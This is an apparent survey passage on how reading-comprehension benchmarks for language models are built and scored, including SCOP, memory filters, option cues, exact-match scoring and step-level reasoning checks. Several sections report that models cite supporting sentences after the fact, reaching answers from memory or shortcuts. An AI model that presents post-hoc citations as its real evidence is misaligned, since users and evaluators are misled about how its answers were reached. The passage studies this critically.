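| Novels, Gemini 2.5 Pro (Du and colleagues) | 79.6 | 10.4 | near 0 | 69.2 | 87% |

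The "added by text" column is a minimum. A model that scores 74.9% with the text and 50.6% without it gets at least 24.3% of the questions right only with the text. It may also have read properly on questions it could have answered anyway. However, a model that only matches words also needs the passage, so a closed-book test does not distinguish word matching from understanding.

A low share can also mean that there was little left for the text to add. Xia deals with this by asking each question a third time with only the passages that contain the evidence. The share of the possible gain that the model achieves is then

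recovered share = (score with full text − score without text) ÷ (score with evidence only − score without text)

For Qwen2.5-14B on HotpotQA, this is (73.3 − 24.1) ÷ (76.7 − 24.1), or about 94%. Xia averages over groups of questions and gets 91%, after leaving out groups in which the evidence did not improve on the closed-book score. All the excluded groups were comparison questions, such as which of two people was born first. The models scored 70% to 78% on these without any evidence, though a guess between two named candidates is right half the time.

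On Xia's artificial texts, which contain nothing the model could remember from training, the same model scored 0% without evidence, 54% with the full text and 90% with the evidence alone. Its whole score came from the text, but the full text gave it only about 60% of the gain that the evidence alone did. So a model can depend entirely on a text and still be poor at finding what it needs there.

### SCOP's filter

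Instead of subtracting the closed-book score, researchers can remove the questions that models answer without the text. Xiao and colleagues did this for the parts of SCOP that ask questions about a passage, which draw on six existing datasets. The procedure has four steps:

1. Select questions that fit the skill. Some must depend on a single supporting sentence, and others on several, with no outside knowledge.
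2. Rewrite each question with its answer. When the answer is a phrase from the text, the result is a yes-no question, such as "Was the author of *Hannibal and Scipio* educated at Exeter College?" When the question has options, each option becomes a statement.
3. Give the rewritten version to Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o without the text. They must answer yes or no, or pick the most sensible statement.
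4. Keep the question only if both models say "no", or both pick a wrong statement.

This filter is strict, but it is a poor measure of memory. The right answer to every yes-no question is "yes", so a model that tends to agree will appear to remember things it has never seen. If both models guessed at random, they would both say "no" only a quarter of the time, and the filter would remove 75% of the questions. With four options per question, it would remove 44%. A few control questions with the wrong college would have shown how often the models say "yes" by default.

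Xiao and colleagues report that their memory check filtered out 33,827 "noise samples" from 37,023 questions. That count must include every question removed at any step, even good ones that didn't fit either skill, because 37,023 is the combined size of the six source datasets and 3,196 is the number of questions left at the end.

Xiao and colleagues don't report how many questions the memory check removed, but their appendix allows a rough upper limit for the single-sentence questions. There were 17,380 of these at the start and 1,535 at the end. They say that the selection step "filtered" about 40% of the questions in two of the datasets and over 50% in the third, which could mean that it kept them or removed them. Either way, about half of the 17,380 were gone before the memory check, so it removed at most about 8,000, which might still be most of the questions it tested. The appendix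 gives no comparable shares for questions that need several sentences, so the published figures don't show how much of the 90% loss was due to memory.

Xiao and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 70B's scores on questions it could answer without the text, which they call memorised, with its scores on the rest. On HotpotQA it scored 62.75% on the memorised questions and 62.58% on the others. The corresponding scores were 32.93% and 30.98% on MuSiQue, another multi-hop dataset, and 49.17% and 46.07% on RACE, a set of English exam questions. They take these differences as a reason to filter out memorised questions. The HotpotQA gap is about one question in 600, which is far too small to distinguish from chance.

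The comparison is also weak evidence of how much memory helps with answers. SCOP scores these questions only on the supporting sentences, which a model that remembers Exeter College still has to find. Memory should therefore make little difference to this score, even if it makes a large difference to answer accuracy.

### What filtering costs

A model that already knows where Nabbes studied may still read the passage properly, but a filter discards the question anyway. The remaining questions are mostly about obscure facts, and their passages may not represent the texts people ask about.

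Filtering also raises the share of questions with wrong reference answers. These questions usually survive because no model gives the wrong reference answer from memory. Suppose 100 of 10,000 questions have wrong reference answers, and a filter removes 90% of the sound questions but none of the faulty ones. The faulty share then rises from 1% to about 9%, so human checking matters more after a strict filter. Du and colleagues checked 100 of their surviving questions and found 95 fully correct, although they had already used a web search to verify the answers.

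The filter removed a question if any of four models answered it correctly without the book. This step accounted for most of the reduction from 11,584 generated questions to 1,124. The models tested afterwards answered between 3.8% and 11.7% of the remaining questions correctly without the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.4%, even though it was one of the four filtering models and had failed every one of these questions before. A single wrong answer therefore does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge.

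Removing questions can also make comparisons between models unfair. Suppose models A and B can each answer 60% of questions by reading, and each has independently memorized the answers to 30%. Both score 72%. If the tester removes every question whose answer A has memorized, A falls to 60% while B stays at 72%, although they read equally well. Filtering with several models reduces this bias if together they have memorized every answer that the compared models have, but a model released later may have memorized answers to the questions that remain.

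SCOP's filter used two of the four models in its main comparison. This doesn't seem to have decided the ranking on multi-hop questions, where Llama came first despite being one of the two, perhaps because memory helps so little in naming sentences. Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi (2026) acknowledge a related problem in *RECON*. GPT-5.1 answered only 4.1% of their questions closed-book after filtering, but they treat this figure as biased downward by construction because GPT-5.1 was one of the filtering models.

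*RECON* avoids most of the memory problem by using invented texts, which are long criminal, medical and financial case files. Moharir and colleagues still removed 190 of the 1,604 questions (12%) because at least two of the three filtering models answered each one correctly without the file. The models can't have remembered invented cases, so they must have guessed or picked up cues in the wording and options. Luck could explain a good part of the 12%, which covers all question formats. On questions with six options, three models guessing independently would produce two or more right answers about 7% of the time.

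### Cues in the answer options

Models can answer some multiple-choice questions from the options alone. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) showed 12 models only the options from three benchmarks, and all scored well above chance. On the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC grid puzzles, GPT-5 got 55.7%. Guessing among the usual four options would give about 25%.

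One question asks which item would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the car engine because it was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. After Balepur and colleagues replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model could no longer find the answer this way.

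But many of the models' written explanations described sounder methods, such as rejecting false statements or inferring the missing question. When a model tried to infer the question on the science items, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it chose the right option and 9% if it chose a wrong one. Balepur and colleagues conclude that options-only success isn't always a flaw, since it may draw on the knowledge that the question is meant to test. They can't rule out that models had seen the questions in training, and they treat the explanations as only tentative evidence of what the models did. Their defence is much weaker for a reading test, because a model that works out the question still hasn't read the passage.

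### "None of the other answers"

Another approach keeps the question but replaces the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then becomes correct. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) did this in *None of the Others* to break the association between a question and a familiar answer, so that a model would have to reject every other option. They later published the work as *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (2026).

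The study gave 16 models two sets of exam questions in English and Spanish. One set had 13,346 questions from MMLU, a public collection covering 57 subjects. The other had 950 questions from Spanish university entrance exams that had never been public. Every model's accuracy fell, by 10% to 93% of its original value. The table shows some of the results on MMLU in English.

| Model | Original | Correct option replaced | Relative drop |
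|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 17% |
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 27% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 29% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 86% |

All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures don't describe current ones. Scores fell least on average for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason before answering. Sánchez Salido and colleagues conclude that training matters more than size. But they didn't ask the other models to reason step by step, so part of the advantage may come simply from working through the options before choosing.

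The main objection is that the replacement changes the task. A model normally has to find the best of four answers, but now it must be confident enough to reject three and choose an option that is rarely correct in ordinary exams. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 9%, while random guessing would score about 25%, so it must have been avoiding the new option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues expected such avoidance and attribute it to reliance on memorised patterns. But a model that always avoided the option would score zero however much it knew. The ranking is also hard to accept as a measure of reasoning, since Llama 2 7B, one of the weakest models, lost proportionally less than GPT-4o.

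The test also doesn't fully block memory. If "Exeter College" is removed from the options for the Nabbes question, a model that has memorized that answer can still choose "None of the other answers" because the college is missing. The test does prevent a model from picking an option because it looks familiar. Altering a fact in the text separates memory from reading more directly.

The comparison between public and private questions somewhat supports the memory explanation. In the first version of the study, the average drop was 57% on MMLU in English and about 50% on the private exams, but the private exams might also differ in subject and difficulty. Sánchez Salido and colleagues originally argued that the drop was larger for questions in their original language, which would also suggest memorisation. Their averages did not support this for MMLU, where the drop was slightly larger in the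 Spanish translation, and they call the differences between languages minimal in their 2026 summary.

Testers could also add "None of the other answers" to questions where it is wrong and measure how often models choose it, to separate weak reasoning from a tendency to avoid that option. They would need human scores on the same questions, since people may avoid it too. Sánchez Salido and colleagues list the comparison with humans as future work.

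## Testing comprehension skill by skill, from one sentence to a whole document

A question that passes a closed-book filter probably needs its text, but a tester still can't tell from a wrong answer what went wrong. The model may have missed the relevant sentence, found it but failed to combine it with another, or failed to follow the text as a whole. SCOP, the source of the Nabbes example, tests for each of these failures with a separate task.

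### SCOP's five skills

Xiao and colleagues define comprehension narrowly. In their account, readers work out the local and global meaning of a text, then combine it with what they already know. SCOP tests models only on the first step, using 4,682 items divided among five skills.

| Skill | Task | Texts (number of items) | Needed for a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating | Name the one supporting sentence and answer a question | Wikipedia passages from SQuAD (479), news from NewsQA (984), children's stories from MCTest (72) | The right sentence |
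| Inferring | Name all the supporting sentences and answer a question | HotpotQA (604), MuSiQue (510), RACE (547) | Exactly the right set of sentences |
| Connecting | Fill the gaps in a text from a list of sentences | School exam passages from SCDE (625), introductions to research papers (169) | Every gap right |
| Organizing | Put given subheadings in their places | Climate news (108), WikiHow guides (146) | Every subheading in the right place |
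| Selecting | Pick out the key sentences | News from SourceSum (143), introductions to research papers (295) | Exactly the right set of sentences |

Locating is meant to need the smallest part of the document, and the last three skills are meant to need the whole document. For locating and inferring, the answer itself doesn't count towards the skill score.

One item that tests whether a model can locate information uses a five-sentence passage about Norman mercenaries. The question is when a man called Hervé served as a Byzantine general. The first sentence gives the date, the 1050s, and the model scores the point by copying out that sentence.

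One connecting item is a passage of advice on becoming more confident, with five gaps and six candidate sentences, such as "Pick up a hobby", "Get rid of fear" and "Speak loudly". The sixth candidate, "Ask for help", fits none of the gaps. A model gets credit only if it fills all five gaps correctly.

A reader can fill most of these gaps without the whole passage, because the text just after the hobby gap mentions a hobby and the text just after the fear gap mentions fear. Kong, Gangal and Hovy (2020), who collected these exam passages for *SCDE*, measured how much the wider context helps. They trained BERT, an early language model, to fill the gaps. It got 66.5% of them right when it saw only the sentences directly before and after each gap, and 71.7% when it saw the whole passage. So a model can do some of the connecting from neighboring sentences alone, at least on passages like these.

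Xiao and colleagues compare connecting to next-sentence prediction, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows another. They preferred to have the model fill a gap because the missing sentence has to fit the text on both sides. *Testing Cross-Lingual Text Comprehension In LLMs Using Next Sentence Prediction* (2025) reports that developers stopped training models on next-sentence prediction because the models learned superficial cues. Gap questions can still contain such cues. In one of SCOP's research introductions, the words after a gap are "breaks up pieces of text", and only one candidate is a phrase that needs a verb, so a model could identify the answer from grammar alone.

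### Finding the supporting sentences

To score the locating task, Xiao and colleagues had to know which sentence supports each answer. SQuAD and NewsQA mark the answer's words in the text, but those words can occur in a sentence that doesn't support the answer. For example, the third sentence of the Nabbes text contains "Thomas Nabbes" but doesn't state that he wrote the play. So they added a check based on similarity of meaning.

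A small language model first turned the question and its answer into a statement, such as "Thomas Nabbes is the author of *Hannibal and Scipio*." An embedding model, which represents sentences as lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings, then scored how similar each sentence of the text was to the statement. Xiao and colleagues converted each similarity into a z-score, which measures how far a sentence stands out from the rest of its text:

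z = (similarity of the sentence − average similarity in the text) ÷ standard deviation of the similarities

Suppose the five sentences of a text have similarities of 0.80, 0.40, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. The average is 0.45 and the standard deviation is about 0.18, so the first sentence has a z-score of about 2. A sentence became a candidate if its z-score was above 1 for SQuAD or above 3 for NewsQA.

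They repeated the procedure with the question alone, and a sentence had to pass both times. One of their examples shows why. A storm disperses the fleet of Richard the Lionheart, and the question is what ruined his plan to reach Acre. The sentence about the storm resembles the full statement because both contain "storm", but on its own it doesn't mention Acre or Richard's plan. A question stayed in the locating set only if its marked sentence was among the candidates.

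The NewsQA threshold can't be quite as described. In a text of *n* sentences, no z-score can be higher than the square root of *n* − 1, so a z-score above 3 requires at least 11 sentences. Xiao and colleagues' sample NewsQA item, about a ferry accident in Bangladesh, has eight. Either the threshold is a misprint or they processed the item differently.

This procedure also makes locating easier, which is a more serious problem. Every SQuAD and NewsQA question that the procedure keeps has a supporting sentence unusually similar to it, so a search tool that compares meanings could find many of these sentences without working out the answer. A high locating score is therefore weak evidence of comprehension, even of single sentences.

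To test inferring, Xiao and colleagues used HotpotQA, MuSiQue and RACE. The first two already had annotated evidence, and they used a grammatical parser to keep questions that break down into at least two smaller ones. RACE had no annotated evidence, so they had GPT-4o-mini and the similarity method choose sentences independently and kept those that both chose. On two small datasets with human annotations, this method agreed well with the annotators, with F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.96. F1 combines precision (the share of chosen sentences that are correct) and recall (the share of correct sentences that were chosen), and a perfect score is 1.

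The method also excluded questions that need everyday knowledge. In one RACE story, an old man gives the king a huge orange and gets a lot of money. A rich man then gives the king a gold cup, hoping for even more, but the king gives him the orange. Xiao and colleagues leave out the question of whether the rich man was happy in the end, because it requires knowing that people are happy when they get what they want. But a reader who can't answer it has missed the point of the story and lacks an adequate situation model in Zwaan and Radvansky's sense. SCOP's inferring task tests whether a model can combine stated facts, which is only part of what psychologists mean by inference.

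### The results

Xiao and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and reported two more in an appendix, including DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025. All six are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current models. The table shows each model's average score across the datasets for each skill.

| | Locating | Inferring | Connecting | Organizing | Selecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
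| Qwen2-72B | 93.2% | 31.6% | 52.8% | 17.8% | 13.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.1% | 46.5% | 25.4% | 30.4% | 13.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.8% | 37.5% | 65.0% | 49.5% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4o | 95.1% | 33.9% | 41.8% | 31.7% | 17.5% |
| Average of these four | 93.6% | 37.4% | 46.2% | 32.4% | 14.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.4% | 44.3% | 56.5% | 28.2% | 12.1% |

The published averages for the four main models are 93.55% for locating, 37.38% for inferring and 31.02% for the three whole-document skills together. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models comprehend local information better than global information, and that all are far from an expert's process. They also point out that the larger proprietary models didn't always score higher. For example, Llama beat GPT-4o at inferring, and Qwen beat GPT-4o at connecting.

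The 18.36% they give as the average for selecting covers only the news articles. The models averaged 10.59% on the research introductions and about 14.5% across the two datasets. The slip doesn't affect the 31.02%, which includes both datasets.

Scores don't decline steadily from local to global skills. Three of the four models did better at connecting than at inferring, although connecting is supposed to be the more global skill. The lower average for the whole-document skills comes entirely from organizing and selecting.

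Besides requiring different amounts of the text, the tasks also differ in text length, subject and type of question. The texts for locating average between 187 and 735 tokens (words or parts of words), while those from HotpotQA average 1,329 and those from MuSiQue 2,413. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the RACE texts average only 338 tokens and the models still named the right sentences for 38% of the questions. But SCOP can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of having to combine sentences.

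A cleaner design would keep the question the same and change only how much text the model gets. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026), a study of how the language of a text affects comprehension, distinguishes between a model given a whole article, which has to search for and integrate information, and a model given only the paragraph with the answer, which mostly has to extract it. The same question can therefore test a fairly global or a fairly local skill.

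Xiao and colleagues also cite correlations between datasets to support their framework, since models that did well on one dataset for a skill generally did well on the others for that skill. This is very weak evidence with so few models. If they used only the four main models, a correlation would have to be above 0.95 to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. The four models' scores also barely differed on the children's stories, where three got 70 of 72 items right and the other got 68.

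### No human baseline

Xiao and colleagues had three people check a sample of items for validity, but they report no human scores on any of the five tasks. Without expert scores, their results can't show how far models are from experts.

Two of SCOP's source datasets do have human scores, but from crowd workers, not experts. *HotpotQA* (2018) compared each original worker's supporting sentences with those of at least three others on 1,000 questions, and used the most favourable comparison. The sets matched exactly only 61.5% of the time. On SCOP's selection of HotpotQA questions, Llama scored 62.6%, Claude 56.1%, Qwen 46.2% and GPT-4o 45.4%.

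Models do even better relative to people on the connecting task. Kong and colleagues gave 144 exam passages to crowd workers, who filled 87.1% of the gaps correctly but completed only 56.3% of the passages without a mistake. On the SCDE passages in SCOP, Qwen completed 72.5%, Claude 69.1% and GPT-4o 58.7%. Only Llama, at 38.9%, scored below the workers. Some of the models may have been trained on these passages, because the exams came from public websites and SCOP's memory filter covered only the locating and inferring questions.

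These comparisons are rough. SCOP's HotpotQA questions were filtered and may be harder than the ones the workers saw, and experts would probably be more careful than crowd workers. Human scores also differ widely between similar tasks. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) reports that workers named exactly the right supporting sentences for 85% of 100 questions from another multi-hop dataset. Still, we can't say that a score of 40% or 60% on SCOP is far below expert level until experts have taken the test.

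### What exact matching does to the scores

SCOP gives no partial credit, so a model scores lower on tasks with longer answers even if it is equally good at each part. Suppose a model finds each supporting sentence with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others. It finds every required sentence 80% of the time if there is one, 64% if there are two, and 41% if there are four. The same happens with gaps and subheadings. Kong and colleagues' workers filled 87% of gaps correctly but got every gap right in only 56% of passages. This is mostly because there is no partial credit, since workers who filled five gaps independently with 87.1% accuracy would get all five right about 50% of the time.

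A model also loses the whole point if it includes an extra sentence. If a text has 40 irrelevant sentences and the model wrongly includes each one 1% of the time, it avoids all of them on about 67% of questions. If it also finds each of two required sentences 80% of the time, its score falls to 43%.

Exact matching explains only part of the drop. If models found each supporting sentence in the inferring task as reliably as they did in the locating task, they would get pairs right about 87% of the time, but they averaged 37%. The rest of the drop could come from longer texts, questions whose evidence doesn't resemble the question, a real difficulty with combining facts, or debatable reference sets. Partial credit would help to separate these causes. The HotpotQA workers matched exactly 61.5% of the time but had an average F1 of 90%, so most of their mismatches were near misses. Xiao and colleagues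 don't report F1 for the models.

In several of SCOP's published samples, a good reader could be marked wrong. One question asks whether Lance King and Han Seung-yeon are both heavy metal vocalists. The reference for Han is a sentence beginning "She is best known as", so a reader who also cites the sentence before it, which names her, gets zero. Another sample comes from MuSiQue, many of whose questions have since proved defective. One of the sample's two "supporting sentences" is really two sentences. The first places the city of Ocala in Northern Florida, which is the answer, and the second gives its population. A model that copies only the first may be marked wrong.

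The organizing task has similar problems. GPT-4o placed the subheading "How methane is measured" one sentence too late in an article, just before a sentence about the difficulty of measuring methane. Xiao and colleagues suggest that it was matching the word "measure". That is plausible, but careful readers might also place the subheading one sentence apart, and the model would be marked wrong either way. In another sample, the reference answer looks wrong because it puts "Mold can cause fall allergies, too" before a sentence about warming and pollen. If the numbering in the printed sample matches the test, a model could be marked correct on this item only by misplacing the subheading.

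Models score lowest on selecting, and its reference answers are probably the least reliable. For the research introductions, Xiao and colleagues matched each sentence of the paper's abstract to the most similar sentence in the introduction and counted that as a key sentence. No expert chose these sentences, and a reader could defend a different selection. According to the task description, models are told how many sentences to choose, but the printed prompt contains no number, only a request for "the most important sentences". A model that picks three excellent sentences when the reference has four scores zero.

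The human check gives a rough idea of the items' quality. Three workers with English-language certificates looked at 50 items from each dataset, and an item counted as valid only if all three accepted it. On average, 81% of the items passed. This may understate their quality, because three raters who each accept a sound item 93% of the time would all accept it only about 80% of the time. But the workers judged whether items met the definition of the task, which is easier than solving them, and they could easily have missed a misplaced subheading. Xiao and colleagues also report 73% agreement between the workers, which can't be plain percentage agreement because all three agreed on at least the 81% of items they accepted.

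### Right answers with the wrong sentences

Locating and inferring require an answer as well as sentences, which lets Xiao and colleagues look for right answers that came by a wrong route. Their inconsistency score is

inconsistency = items with a right answer and wrong supporting sentences ÷ all items

GPT-4o's figure rose from 2.32% in the locating task to 18.29% in the inferring task. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models take shortcuts when they can't identify all the evidence, which they call "slacking off".

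A simpler explanation for the rise is that GPT-4o named the wrong sentences for about 5% of locating items and 66% of inferring items, so over 13 times as many cases could count as inconsistent. The table shows how often each model still answered correctly after naming the wrong sentences, calculated from the published figures.

| | Share of all items: locating | Share of all items: inferring | Share of items with wrong sentences: locating | Share of items with wrong sentences: inferring |
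|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | 4.3% | 22.5% | 63% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.5% | 19.7% | 64% | 37% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.8% | 12.8% | 66% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 2.3% | 18.3% | 47% | 28% |

The models named the wrong set of sentences much more often in the inferring task than in the locating task, partly because an exact match is harder when a question needs several sentences. But when they named the wrong set, they were less likely to answer correctly in the inferring task. So the figures don't show that the models were more prone to reach correct answers through shortcuts when a question needed several sentences.

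A user might care more about how many right answers lacked the right evidence. GPT-4o named the right sentences for 33.9% of inferring items, and its answer accuracy was at most 52.2%. Even if it answered all the items in that 33.9% correctly, at least 35% of its right answers came with the wrong set of sentences, though scoring by exact match inflates this share.

The score also relies on the model's own report of its evidence, and a model can answer from memory and find a matching sentence afterwards. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) therefore calls a citation faithful only if the answer causally depended on the cited document. SCOP's prompt asks for the supporting sentences before the answer, so they could influence it, but the model may have determined its answer before it writes anything.

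Rewarding correct answers doesn't seem to stop models from adding citations after the fact. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared search agents trained this way with the models they were built from. For one agent, Search-R1, the rate of such citations changed by −1.2 to +4.3 percentage points across four datasets, and none of the changes was distinguishable from chance.

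A model can also use a shortcut to cite the correct supporting sentences. *A Simple Approach to Jointly Rank Passages and Select Relevant Sentences* (2021) found that 60% of the supporting sentences in HotpotQA's training questions are the first sentence of their passage, and 70% of the questions have exactly two supporting sentences. A model that finds the two relevant passages and cites the first sentence of each will often be right without reading the rest.

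The prompt may have encouraged loose citation. In its worked example for inferring, the question is whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answer is "yes", but one of the two sentences cited for it describes *Ed Wood*, an American film about the man, and doesn't give his nationality. Every model was given this example of a right answer with inadequate evidence before it answered the HotpotQA and MuSiQue questions.

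Xiao and colleagues also gave the models the full set of reference sentences for the inferring questions. All four answered more accurately, and Claude gained the most, at 13.21%. They take this as evidence that a correct comprehension process improves answers. The gains do show that difficulty finding the evidence had limited the models' accuracy. But supplying the right sentences also removes most of the search, which would help even a system that only matches words. The *HotpotQA* study found a similar benefit with a much simpler system in 2018. The system's answers had an F1 of 58.3 with ten paragraphs, 63.6 with the two relevant ones, and 67.0 with only the supporting sentences.

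### How much evidence a question needs

SCOP assumes that each question has one definite set of supporting sentences. Hwang, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?*, examined this assumption. They built a set of 776 statements about exam passages and had three experts label how much of the passage a reader needs to judge each statement. All three experts had experience tutoring for English exams or writing reading questions.

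The researchers use the term "evidence scope" for how much of a text a reader needs to check a statement. They distinguish three cases, illustrated with a story about Mia, who wins a baking competition. A single sentence is enough to check that Mia's specialty was a chocolate cake. Checking that she loved baking and won first place takes two sentences from different parts of the story. The story never mentions her brother Sam wanting to learn baking from her, so the evidence for that statement is insufficient, and a reader has to go through the whole text to be sure.

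Pronouns make the boundary less clear. Hwang and colleagues count a sentence with "she" as sufficient by itself if she is a frequently mentioned character whom readers easily recognise, but not if they have to look back to find out who she is. This rule is sensible, but it is a convention, and under a different one the Han Seung-yeon question would need another sentence.

Hwang and colleagues then asked eight models to judge the evidence scope of each statement. They scored the models by macro F1, which averages F1 over the three categories, counting each equally. GPT-4o did best with 74.8 out of 100, followed by the open model Qwen2.5-32B with 73.5. The experts scored 87.0, which gives an idea of how consistent trained people are at the task, although they had an advantage because their own labels helped determine the correct ones.

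The models were much better at judging whether the statements were true, where GPT-4o scored 84.4, than at counting the sentences a reader needs, where none scored above 48. They usually named too few. On average, 89% of the sentences GPT-4o selected were on the experts' list, but it found only 79% of the sentences on that list. Under SCOP, a model would get no credit for an item if it missed even one sentence on the list.

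One case suggests that a model can reach an answer soundly even if it cites incomplete evidence. In a story about an island where the feelings live, Love asks Sadness for help, and the reply is that the speaker is too sad and needs to be alone. The model must judge the statement "Sadness wanted to stay alone." The experts required two sentences as evidence, the reply and the sentence before it, which identifies the speaker. GPT-4o used both in its written explanation but then classified the statement as needing only one. SCOP's measure would count a right answer that cited only the reply as inconsistent, even though the explanation contains the complete argument.

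Hwang and colleagues see this as a gap between reasoning and "metacognitive awareness", meaning that models solve problems without recognising what they relied on. This case fits that description, but in others a model may actually have used fewer sentences than the experts consider necessary, for example by guessing who was speaking. Comparing the model's list with the experts' can't show which of these happened.

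Longer reasoning didn't help Qwen3-32B on evidence scope. It scored 62.6 with its thinking mode on and 65.4 with it off. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the task depends more on recognising categories than on reasoning in several steps. But one comparison on one model can't settle the question, and the models tested are now old.

### Broader skill profiles

Other researchers have divided reading into more skills but scored only the answers. *MRCEval* (Ma, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on 13 skills with 2,103 multiple-choice questions from existing datasets. GPT-4o got 90.9% on questions about people, places and other entities in a text, 38.2% on relations between entities, and 81.5% on multi-hop questions. No model got more than 59.4% overall.

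On MRCEval, GPT-4o did more than twice as well on multi-hop questions as on relations, which are often local facts. That doesn't look much like SCOP's decline from local to global. The results don't contradict each other, because the two tests use different questions and MRCEval is multiple-choice. But they suggest that how weak models appear at combining facts depends a good deal on whether the test scores the answer or the exact evidence.

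MRCEval's scores also reflect how Ma and colleagues chose the questions. They kept only questions that at least one of three small models got wrong, which favours difficult questions but also questions with wrong reference answers. They list 24 questions about relations, but the scores make sense only if there were about 110.

When a text contradicted common knowledge, GPT-4o answered only 12% of questions according to the text and DeepSeek-V3 9%, while the much smaller Mistral 7B did so for 52%. Ma and colleagues think that larger models remember more facts and rely on them too much. If so, the problem may have eased since, because the newer models in *When the Text Is Silent* followed the text in such conflicts, though on an easier kind of task.

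Neither SCOP nor MRCEval establishes that its list of skills describes how models differ. One way to check is to see whether a model's skill scores predict its performance on new questions. *SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does this with cognitive diagnosis models, a statistical method from educational testing. A language model first labels the skills each question needs, and the method then estimates each tested model's skills from its pattern of right and wrong answers. *SkillEval* reports that these estimates predict performance on unseen questions more accurately than average scores do.

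This is better evidence for a set of skills than correlations among four models. But the estimates are still based on which answers were right. If a model regularly gets multi-hop questions right by matching words, its profile will show a high level of multi-hop reasoning, and predictions from that profile will stay accurate as long as new questions allow the same shortcut.

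## Checking written reasoning step by step and as a whole

A model can give the right answer and list the correct sentences even when its argument is faulty. If the model also writes out its reasoning, a reader who has the text can check the argument. Chu and colleagues developed a procedure for doing this with multi-hop questions and applied it to three open models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Ministral-3-8B.

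### Three checks on a trace

The procedure starts with the individual steps. A step is substantive if deleting it would remove a fact, an inference, a calculation, the identification of a person or thing, or a judgement about what the evidence covers. Plans, headings and restatements of the question don't count. Each substantive step gets a score ℓ of 1 if the evidence or earlier steps support everything in it, and 0 otherwise. Local soundness is the product of these scores:

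L = ℓ₁ × ℓ₂ × … × ℓₙ

A single unsupported step therefore makes L = 0 for the whole trace.

The other two checks concern the trace as a whole. Alignment (A) is 1 if the trace pursues what the question asks for, with the same entity, relation, conditions and type of answer. Closure (C) is 1 if the claims in the trace, taken as true, establish the answer the model gives. A fact that appears only in the text can't fill a gap in the trace. Global sufficiency requires both:

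G = A × C

Chu and colleagues call a trace reliable if L and G are both 1. They say a response with L = 1 and G = 0 is in the local-global gap.

Their film example shows how this can happen. Qwen3-8B had to say which film's director was born first, and wrote five steps:

1. Norman Jewison directed *Moonstruck*.
2. Jewison was born in 1926.
3. Nicole Holofcener directed *Please Give*.
4. Holofcener was born in 1960.
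5. Jewison was born before Holofcener.

The evidence states the first four claims, and the fifth follows from the two dates, so L = 1. The trace compares the directors' birth dates, as the question requires, so A = 1. But the claims show that the answer is *Moonstruck*, and the model submitted *Please Give*, so C = 0 and G = 0. The trace already contained everything needed for the right answer, so more evidence or reasoning wouldn't have helped.

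A reasoning trace can fail on alignment while passing every other check. Suppose a model is asked where the author of *Hannibal and Scipio* was educated. It writes that Nabbes wrote the play and was born in Worcestershire, and answers "Worcestershire". The text supports both steps, and they establish where Nabbes was born, but the question was where he was educated.

### Questions that no sound trace could answer

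A trace can't be sound if the text doesn't support the reference answer. Chu and colleagues therefore had two people screen 1,300 questions before anyone judged a response. The screeners kept a question only if it was clear, the passages supported exactly one answer, and the reference answer matched that answer. Another person settled disagreements, and one third of the questions failed the screening.

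| Dataset | Screened | Rejected | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 300 | 22 | 7% |
| HotpotQA | 400 | 67 | 17% |
| MuSiQue | 600 | 345 | 58% |

The most common defect, in 165 questions, was a missing link between facts. The Nabbes question would have this defect if nothing in the text showed that the "Thomas" who went to Exeter College was the playwright. Another 155 questions were ambiguous or badly posed, 65 lacked a necessary fact, 34 had the wrong reference answer, and 15 had conflicting evidence or several possible answers. MuSiQue's questions were made by chaining single-fact questions together, which may be why so many have a missing link.

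The MuSiQue figure depends partly on how strict the screening was. The two screeners disagreed about 117 questions across the three datasets, and the third person rejected all but five. Counting only the questions that both screeners independently rejected still removes 262 of the 600 MuSiQue questions, or 44%.

The defects in MuSiQue affect more than one study because it is a popular benchmark. On the 230 questions with a missing fact or link, a model can match the reference answer only by adding something the text doesn't say, and ordinary accuracy scoring counts that answer as correct. SCOP's inferring task also draws on MuSiQue. Xiao and colleagues applied their own filters, but nobody has established how many of those items are defective.

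### Judging the steps before seeing the answer

The three models answered the 866 remaining questions. Six annotators labelled the responses, two to each response, without knowing which model had written it. No annotator saw more than one response to the same question. They worked in four passes:

1. They read the question, evidence and trace, marked the substantive steps, and judged whether each was sound.
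2. They judged alignment from the same material.
3. They saw the submitted answer and judged closure.
4. They saw the reference answer and judged whether the submitted answer was correct and whether the trace established the reference answer.

The order matters because a person who knows that an answer is right may be more forgiving of a weak step. The order can't remove this bias entirely, because a trace's conclusion is often clear before the final line, and the annotators could work out the right answer from the evidence.

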